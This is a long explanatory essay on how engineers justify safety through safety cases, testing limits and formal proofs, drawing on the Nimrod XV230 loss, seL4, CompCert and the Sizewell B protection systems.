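Nobody can justify these numbers, but the case for the collider's safety is strong because the white dwarf argument relies heavily on observed stars and was designed to work even if Hawking is wrong. Another derivation of Hawking's result from the same assumptions would have added much less, however carefully checked.

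## How do engineers justify the safety of a system they cannot prove safe?

Testing alone can't show that a system is safe when its failures must be extremely rare. A fault that would bring down an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of that type of aircraft, which allows roughly one such failure in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another n. Engineers would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, to establish that a system meets this standard.

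Engineers manage with far less testing because they know other things about the system. If they are already 95 per cent sure that its software has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without a failure, it will probably run for another 10n hours without one. But they need a reason for that initial confidence, and a formal proof that the software meets its specification can be only part of that reason. Engineers in many industries set out the whole justification in a safety case.

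### From rules to arguments

Until 1974, British law on safety at work was mostly a patchwork of detailed rules for particular industries. Regulators added rules after accidents and couldn't keep up with new technology. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes how this changed. A 1965 Act already required nuclear operators to produce safety cases to get a licence. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then set general goals and let employers decide how to meet them, and safety cases spread as a way to show that the goals had been met. In 1988 an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to a 1992 law that required safety cases for offshore installations.

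Cullen thought an operator should write the safety case mainly to satisfy itself that its activities were safe, and should keep discussing it with the regulator. Other industries have since adopted safety cases, and AI companies have begun to use them for their most capable models, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

The Ministry of Defence's standard definition requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. To be compelling, the case must have evidence that would convince a competent reader who began with doubts. To be comprehensible, it must make sense to the people who act on it, including, for an aircraft, those who fly and repair it. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The ministry presumably wanted true premises as well,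 since a valid argument can start from false ones.

These demands can conflict, because a thorough case may be too long for anyone to follow, and a clear and persuasive one may leave out an important hazard.

### A small safety case

The earlier claim was that a footbridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing in fifty years, with at most 400 people on it and winds below 30 metres per second. The engineers identify four hazards: crowds, wind, rust and lorries hitting the supports. Their safety case might contain these subclaims.

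| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 400 people put less than a third of the breaking load on the beams | Stress calculations and a test with water tanks |
| Winds below 30 metres per second can't shake the deck dangerously | Wind-tunnel tests on a model |
| Inspectors will find a rusting joint before it becomes weak | Local rusting rates and an inspection every two years |
| No lorry can reach the supports | A survey of the concrete barriers |
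| No other hazard adds much to the risk | A study of past collapses and a survey of the riverbed |

Each subclaim also needs a figure for its risk, because the risks add up. Five risks of two in ten million each would together reach the limit of one in a million. The engineers assume that the owner will close the bridge in stronger winds, limit the crowd to 400 and keep paying for inspections. They should state these assumptions, because the owner may not know that the argument depends on them.

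Now a maintenance worker points out that four of the joints are inside a hollow beam, where inspectors can't see them. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. The inspections no longer support the third subclaim, though the hidden joints may not be rusting. The engineers cut hatches in the beam, find one rusty joint, replace it and add all four to the inspection list. They also record the objection and their response, so that nobody later welds the hatches shut to keep out the rain.

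### Toulmin's parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that formal logic is a poor guide to how people such as lawyers defend their claims. He divided an argument into six parts. In the footbridge example, the claim might be that a joint will hold until the next inspection, and the data are that it has lost 3 per cent of its thickness. The warrant connects the data to the claim: joints hold if they have lost less than a tenth of their thickness. The backing for the warrant is a series of laboratory tests. A qualifier, such as "almost certainly", gives the strength of the claim, and a rebuttal gives the conditions under which it would fail, such as someone spreading salt on the deck every winter.

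In the 1990s, Tim Kelly and his colleagues at the University of York drew on Toulmin's account when they developed goal structuring notation, or GSN, a way to draw safety cases as diagrams. Rectangles contain the claims, called "goals", with the main goal at the top. Parallelograms show the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, such as "argue over each hazard", and circles at the bottom show the evidence. Other symbols mark assumptions, justifications and context. The original notation had no symbol for Toulmin's rebuttal, so an engineer could draw a complete diagram without recording any objections.

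Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that he has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. He warns that complicated diagrams give false comfort, and that people who set out to show that something is safe may fit their reasoning to that conclusion. Kelly himself listed the "illusion of pictures" among the traps in writing safety cases.

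### Two kinds of doubt

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, says there are only two kinds of doubt about a safety case. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are true and whether people know enough about the system and its surroundings. If engineers write the argument in a formal language, a program can check the reasoning and remove nearly all of the logic doubt, but it can't check whether a premise about the physical system is true, such as the premise that a beam has no rust inside.

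Rushby gives the example of a philosophical argument for the existence of God that he had checked by computer. The proof is formally correct, but it would convert few people. Most would look more closely at the premises and at what the formal conclusion means, and Rushby wants the reviewers of a safety case to do the same.

He doesn't expect engineers to turn everything into logic. Some formal steps would only record that a claim holds "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached. To reduce epistemic doubt, engineers should break large expert judgements into smaller ones that are easier to check, and claim no more than they need. A detailed simulation of braking gives the car's exact deceleration at every moment, but the safety case may need only the car's maximum stopping distance. Experts can check that limit more easily than all the equations behind the simulation.

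Rushby expects it to be much harder to show that a list of hazards is complete than to show that each item on it is correct. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had this problem when they left a reaction out of their calculation because they wrongly assumed it was unimportant.

He also thinks computers have made Toulmin's scheme less useful. An author writing on paper has to anticipate objections, whereas a reviewer with a proof checker can remove an assumption and see at once which conclusions fail. This works well for logic doubt. But no one could have found the maintenance worker's objection by exploring the formal argument, so engineers still need a place to record objections like hers.

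### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) built their method, *Assurance 2.0*, on this distinction. They judge whether the evidence supports the premises, then treat the rest of the argument as something close to a proof. They want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that the subclaims together guarantee the claim above them. In the footbridge case, the first four subclaims guarantee the main claim only if the fifth, which rules out other hazards, is also true. Bloomfield and Rushby call a premise of this kind a side-claim. If the engineers left it out, the argument would have a gap, and they could overlook a doubt. When they can't yet support a side-claim, they can insert one that reads "something missing here" as a reminder.

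To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it distinguishes a claim C from its opposite. One measure of the weight of evidence E comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and Jack Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose C is the claim that the hidden joints are sound, and E is an inspection report that mentions no rust. While the beam was closed, inspectors would have written the same report whether the joints were sound or rusty, so its weight was log 1, or zero. After the engineers cut the hatches, a clean report might have a probability of 0.98 if the joints are sound and 0.05 if they are rusty. The ratio is about 20, so the same report is now good evidence that the joints are sound.

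Engineers also separate a measurement from what it means. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in bombers that had returned from missions. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These numbers were correct, but they covered only bombers that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that bombers hit in the engines were often not coming back, so the extra armour should go on the engines, even though the fuselage seemed to need it more.

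Their method makes a search for defeaters part of writing the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support a claim, as with the hidden joints, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, the claim counts as unsupported until the team shows that the objection is mistaken, fixes the problem, or examines the remaining doubt and accepts it as negligible. If a subclaim turns out to be false, the claim above it becomes unsupported but not false, since the bridge may be perfectly safe even if nobody can inspect it properly. (The four-colour theorem was likewise true despite Kempe's bad proof.)

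Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its authors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This standard is demanding, but a case's authors still have to judge when they have met it, and they may stop finding objections because they have run out of time or imagination. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also notes that the method sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. Engineers have to choose one for each system.

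### Formal arguments and numbers for confidence

Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA, asked in 2015 whether formal safety arguments were a solution in search of a problem. He thought it unclear whether formalising an argument improves it enough to justify the cost, and pointed out that fewer people can read the result. Losing readers is a serious concern for safety cases. If the footbridge case had been written in symbolic logic, the maintenance worker might never have noticed that it relied on inspections she knew to be impossible. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping an ordinary-language version alongside the formal one, but then someone has to check that the two agree.

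Graydon and his colleague Michael Holloway also examined twelve methods for calculating how confident people should be in a safety case. In the abstract of *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they observe that proponents of such methods usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, but seldom test the methods by experiment or against past cases. When Graydon and Holloway altered the proponents' examples, they found that all twelve methods could give implausible results.

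Suppose, as a deliberately crude example, that a method averages the confidence in ten subclaims, all of which must be true. If confidence is 99 per cent in nine of them and 1 per cent in the other, the average is about 89 per cent, even though the argument almost certainly fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods try to measure confidence and check the argument's logic at the same time. Their own method checks the logic first and only then multiplies the confidence in the subclaims. Five subclaims at 99 per cent each give about 95 per cent. Deleting the subclaim about rust raises the product to 96 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is odd, but answer that the shorter argument is no longer deductive, so the engineers would have to repair it before calculating anything. They use the numbers to compare versions of a case and attach little meaning to the absolute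 values. They had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

Even 95 per cent confidence in the safety case leaves a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong. If the bridge would then have a one in a thousand chance of collapsing, the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg puts the overall risk at about fifty times what the engineers claimed.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not get to. The fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling.

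The Nimrod fleet's safety case was written between 2001 and 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been done with proper care.

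According to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings it gave the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ signed the work off without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable", which the review says it plainly was not. Army Technology reported that the head of that team said the possibility of such an explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher.

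Both of Rushby's kinds of doubt applied here. The argument was that the aircraft was safe because its hazards were under control, but nobody had dealt with 40 per cent of them, so the conclusion didn't follow. A careful reading or a simple check for claims without evidence would have exposed this. But no such check could have shown that "Tolerable" was the wrong classification, because that required knowledge of the duct, the fuel system and the history of leaks.

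The people who worked on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record was weaker evidence than they thought. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, thirty years without a catastrophic fire would by themselves suggest only an even chance of another thirty. When work on the safety case began, the fleet also had only about twelve years of experience with its permanent mid-air refuelling equipment, which dated from about 1989. The aircraft were ageing and flying more demanding operations too. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 was also a clear warning.

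Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had become thick, glossy documents that gave people a false sense of security. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended shorter ones, written by the armed forces themselves with help from those who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the other four, including the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

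### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. She made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), a paper that had circulated since 2011. She proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that research has found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

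Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only at the end of a project. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection.

Others doubt that safety cases make the bias worse. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer from it as badly. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen companies submit the same material under both systems and noticed no systematic difference in how assessors treated it. These are the impressions of experienced people, but if assessors share a bias under both systems, comparing the two would not reveal it.

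Assurance 2.0 adopts much of Leveson's remedy. Besides recording defeaters, a company can ask a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. This is easier than writing the original case, because one strong objection is enough. A related method starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. This changes what people look for, but it still works only if the list of reasons is complete.

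Independent reviewers can also help if they do their job. The Nimrod case nominally had an independent adviser, but the adviser failed in that role and made matters worse because its signature reassured everyone else. A reviewer needs to know enough about the aircraft to question the evidence and have enough time to read it. Auditors also have to look beyond the paperwork. In an earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove, in London, a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen that audits had followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

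Engineers can also keep the case up to date. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. For the Nimrod, this would have meant reopening the argument when the refuelling equipment was added and again after the duct burst in 2004. For the footbridge, it means the owner tells the engineers before allowing a festival on it. An updated case can still be biased, but new experience gives engineers more chances to find out that they were wrong.

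### Fallacies in real safety arguments

In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease published a list of fallacies to look for in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real ones. The list includes circular reasoning, ambiguous language and leaving out important evidence. A proof checker would catch few of these. It can't detect that a word changes its meaning between two claims if the engineers used one symbol for both meanings, and it can't detect that they left out evidence. Checklists and critical readers are probably more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby try to prevent some errors by allowing only five types of step in an argument, each with its own conditions to check.

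The Military Aviation Authority found a more basic fault in the safety cases it regulates. Too often, it says, they collected safety evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. A reviewer of such a document has no reasoning to check for fallacies. As with published proofs, none of this evidence gives an error rate.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Supporters of safety cases usually point to the industries that adopted them. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies to Leveson that Britain introduced them offshore because Cullen's careful inquiry had concluded that detailed rules alone were not enough, and not for reasons of cost or politics. This is a good reason to think the decision was sincere and well informed, but it doesn't show that the safety cases worked. Even a fall in accidents after 1992 would be hard to attribute to them, because a new regulator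 had also taken over offshore safety and companies had their own reasons to be more careful after Piper Alpha.

Civil aviation makes the comparison harder still. Airliners have an excellent safety record, although the guidelines for certifying their software mostly list the evidence manufacturers must produce and leave the argument unstated. Rushby thinks the people who wrote the guidelines probably had an argument in mind. If so, having a good argument may matter more than having each manufacturer write one out, at least for a kind of system engineers already understand well.

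Habli and colleagues point out that people can ask of every safety activity whether it works and whether it is worth the cost, and that most of these questions have no answer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the benefits of safety cases. Serious accidents are so rare that comparing a few projects that used safety cases with a few that didn't would reveal little. A more practical experiment would give several teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it, ask only some of them to write a safety case, and count the hazards each team missed.

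## Which parts of a system are worth proving formally, and what does the proof leave open?

Even if engineers tested an airliner's control system for a billion hours without a failure, they could not be confident that it met the standard of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours of testing is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below a certain limit, engineers need a test that a system at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time. With λ set to the limit, this requires t = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For the airliner standard, the test would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

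Running many copies at once divides the testing time among them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a standard ten times as strict and found that even 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years. A company can now run a million simulated copies and accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that test results predict reliability only if the inputs resemble those in real use. A simulator omits whatever its developers didn't think of, just as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb left a reaction out of their calculations.

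Engineers could also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Frequent bugs tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from failure data on six programs and estimated that finding just the last bug testers would have to remove would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A third idea is to write several versions of the program and let them vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one run in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.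 Tests can't establish independence for very reliable versions. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers who ran them for a century would still have a 92 per cent chance of never seeing a joint failure.

Testing works well for more modest claims. About 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than 10⁻³, and 30,000 support 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to test for values down to about 10⁻⁴. Stronger claims have to rest partly on reasoning about how the system works.

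Littlewood and Strigini doubted that proofs could supply all of this reasoning. They expected better techniques to make mistakes in proofs much rarer, but didn't think formal methods could rule out a mismatch between the formal description and the real product. They wrote that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

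### A published proof about clocks

Many aircraft rely on computers to fly. No single computer is reliable enough, so several identical ones do the same calculations and vote on the result. Their clocks must be closely synchronised, or they will use sensor readings taken at different moments. The designers of an experimental fighter, the AFTI-F16, tried to do without synchronised clocks. On one test flight, each computer classified the others as failed, although no hardware had failed, and the pilot flew home on a single computer.

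Averaging the clocks doesn't work if one of them is faulty. Suppose two sound clocks, A and C, read 2:00 and 2:01, and a faulty clock B shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. If A and C each move to the average of the three readings they receive, A goes back 20 seconds and C goes forward 20 seconds, so the gap between them grows from 60 seconds to 100.

Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith published a method that tolerates such clocks. Each computer averages the differences between its own clock and the others, but counts any difference larger than a limit Δ as zero. Let δ be the largest acceptable gap between sound clocks, and ε the largest error in reading another clock. When two sound computers read a third sound clock, their estimates differ by at most 2ε. When they read a faulty clock, their estimates can differ by δ + 2Δ. With n clocks, of which m are faulty, the averages stay within δ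 of each other if

δ ≥ 2ε + 2mΔ/(n − m)

Δ must be at least δ + ε, since otherwise the computers might ignore sound clocks. Substituting δ + ε for Δ gives

δ ≥ 2nε/(n − 3m)

More than two-thirds of the clocks must be sound, so three clocks can't tolerate a faulty one. With four clocks, one of them faulty, and reading errors of up to a microsecond, the method can keep the sound clocks within 8 microseconds of each other.

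This outline ignores clock drift between adjustments and differences in when the computers adjust. Lamport and Melliar-Smith's full proof dealt with both, and it was unusually detailed. Even so, John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke could not convince themselves of every step after several days of study, so they checked the proof by computer. They report in *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (1993) that four of the five lemmas were false or otherwise flawed and that the main induction was incorrect. The induction started from a gap strictly below δ in one period but showed only that it was approximately below δ in the next, so a tiny excess in each period could add up over thousands of periods.

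The method still worked, but under slightly different conditions. The difference matters because engineers build the clock hardware to those conditions. The initial check took one person a little over a month. Rushby (1994) later adapted the formal proof to a modified method in a few days.

Rushby and von Henke proved a property of a method but did not verify any program or circuit that carries it out. They assumed that at most m computers are faulty, that sound clocks drift slowly and that reading errors stay below ε. Their specification also contained a flaw. It defined a good clock as one whose rate is wrong by strictly less than ρ/2, where ρ is the permitted drift. Bill Young, who repeated the verification with a different program, pointed out that no clock, not even a perfect one, satisfies this definition when ρ is zero. A proof checker accepts such a definition because any statement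 is true of things that can't exist. Rushby and von Henke changed the definition and then verified that their axioms were consistent.

### A kernel and a compiler

Engineers have also proved properties of working programs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so if it goes wrong, no program running on it is safe. *seL4*, a 2010 paper by its developers, describes 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The developers wrote an abstract specification and gave a machine-checked proof that the C code always follows it. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, later extended the proof to the binary code the processor runs, so users with the right processor and settings no longer have to trust the compiler.

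seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that the assembly language and start-up code are correct, and that operations on caches, which hold fast temporary copies of memory, don't affect the kernel's behaviour. The last assumption holds if the kernel uses cache operations correctly, but it hasn't always done so. Release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a fix for some 32-bit Arm processors, on which the kernel could crash because it performed cache operations on memory that was no longer mapped.

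None of the verified versions accounts for the hardware that translates memory addresses for devices, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*. Without correct translation, a network card could overwrite another program's memory. By 2024, seL4's developers had verified 18 of the 32 configurations they offered. An audit of the code outside the proofs found further problems, and the seL4 project credits Anthropic with reporting some of them. While extending the proofs to new configurations, the developers also found several of the faults they fixed in July 2026.

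The CompCert compiler is a rare case of proved software that has been tested alongside unproved competitors. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and it can change the program's meaning by mistake, especially when making it faster. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France proved that any translation CompCert produces behaves in a way the original program allows. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of feeding random C programs to many compilers and comparing what the translations did. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, translated some valid programs wrongly. But CompCert's errors came from parts outside the proof, and the researchers found none in the proved optimisation stages after about six years of processor time.

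One problem came from the formal description of the processor, which set no limit on a number used in one instruction. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available. The next program in the chain rejected it, so nobody ran a wrong translation. Six years of random testing is far too short to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the comparison is still strong evidence that the proof helped, because the same test found errors in the corresponding stages of the other compilers.

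### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a computer fails. The developers had proved that their code kept the computers consistent, given assumptions about the network, the disks and the operating system.

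Fonseca and colleagues read code and ran tests and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code between the proved part and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was a mistake in the proved protocols. One system could give inconsistent results when the network delivered the same packet twice, which its developers had assumed would not happen.

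This is a small sample of research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about other verified systems. The location of the bugs is more informative, because the proofs seem to have removed errors from the protocols that keep computers consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right.

### Provable security

Cryptographers call an encryption scheme "provably secure" if they have proved that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the scheme's security remains conditional on that assumption.

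The theorem may also give little protection at the key sizes people use, as the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have often complained. Suppose that turning an attack into a solution of the hard problem takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack itself, and that the best way to solve the problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second could complete 2⁴⁰ steps in under twenty minutes.

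In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Experts believed it had been proven secure against attackers who can have other messages decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof had a gap that nobody could close in general, although other cryptographers soon found a proof for RSA itself. The same year James Manger described an attack on programs that revealed, through an error message or a delay, which of two checks a message had failed. Even a correct proof did not rule out this attack, because the model it used did not include error messages or delays.

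Researchers had proved that Wi-Fi's procedure for agreeing on a key keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that they could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, which let them decrypt messages. The key stayed secret, as the earlier researchers had proved, but their model didn't include when a device installs it.

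A gap between the model and the real system is worse when someone is looking for it. Ordinary use may never produce the sequence of messages that exposes a flaw, but an attacker who has read the proof's assumptions will try to violate them.

### Is proving programs a mistake?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people would never trust program proofs the way they trust mathematical proofs. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result elsewhere, but program proofs are so long and dull that nobody would want to read them. They also doubted that anyone could write a good specification for a large system, and pointed out that real programs keep changing.

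The clock proof is evidence against part of this. In *Formal Verification of the Interactive Convergence Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, Rushby and von Henke (1989) observe that, as far as they knew, the "social process" of informal scrutiny had missed all the flaws they found. Changes also caused less trouble than De Millo and his coauthors expected. To drop an inconvenient assumption about how the clocks start, Rushby and von Henke deleted it and reran the proofs, and only a few lemmas needed adjusting.

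But people still had to read the specification. Young's discovery about perfect clocks came from the kind of scrutiny De Millo and his coauthors described. Rushby and von Henke wanted a proof that would convince a human reviewer, not "a mere grunt of assent" from a machine, and they used their formal proof to write a readable one.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection, that nobody could prove a running program correct, even in principle. He argued that people can prove theorems about a program as an abstract text, but only experience can show how the physical machine running it behaves. Ten computer scientists complained in an angry letter to the journal that he was attacking a claim no serious researcher made. The logician Jon Barwise compared program proofs with applied mathematics, in which people prove things about a model and then have to ask how well the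 model fits reality.

Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, and seL4's list of assumptions reflects this limit. But the same limit applies to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which are still worth doing. Because of the proof, seL4's users don't have to find out by experience whether thousands of lines of code work for every sequence of requests. They still have to find out whether the unproved code is sound and whether the processor behaves as described, though everyone else who uses the same processor also helps to test it.

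### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby combined a test that can support only a modest claim with a proof that may be wrong. Their example was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it has no faults. Its required failure probability was therefore no more than 10⁻³ per demand. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so it might plausibly have no design faults.

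Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such systems is a mistake if some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, but multiplying their failure probabilities gives one in a million.

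Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by using a different probability for the simple channel. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if there is no demand on which it would fail. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. The bound is pessimistic because it counts an imperfect B as failing whenever A does. The equality holds because B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, so for someone who knows p_A and p_B, A's failure on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B is perfect. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁵. Hard demands are no longer a problem, because about 99 of a hundred backups developed in the same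 way would handle every demand, however hard.

The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe by itself and the two share very little equipment. The definition of failure must also be right, because a channel can perfectly satisfy the wrong requirement and still leave the system unsafe.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If the developers misunderstood the reactor, both channels are probably worse than they seem. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that p_A and p_B are 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, or that they are 1.8 × 10⁻³ and 1.8 × 10⁻². The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults that affect both channels, which gives a bound of roughly

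C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which makes the total about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

For a given amount of work, engineers can usually reduce p_B more than p_A. Nobody can realistically prove 100,000 lines of code free of faults, and supporting a claim of a tenfold lower p_A by testing takes ten times as many test demands. If B is small enough, a formal proof can lower p_B directly. The proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because its specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

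Improving the channels eventually stops helping. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. At that point engineers would do better to look for mistakes in the requirements that both channels share.

### Perfect monitoring of the wrong thing

Aircraft can't just shut down when something goes wrong, but their designers can add a simple monitor that watches a complex system and raises an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to this arrangement and describe two incidents that show how much the monitor's usefulness depends on what it checks.

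On 12 May 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, their Airbus A300 rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above that threshold as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. Its alarm triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while. The monitor had worked as specified, so a formal proof that it met its specification would only have increased people's confidence in it.

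On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for managing fuel and had given control to the one that appeared healthier, but that computer couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have a monitor check a property from the safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. Such a monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

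### What engineers choose to prove

Aviation standards already direct the most effort to the most critical software. DO-178C, published in 2011, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could cause a crash to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Related guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite suggest that a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor can together meet Level A. The supplement DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they justify the method and its assumptions, but they still have to test the software on the computer that will run it. On the A380, Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs.

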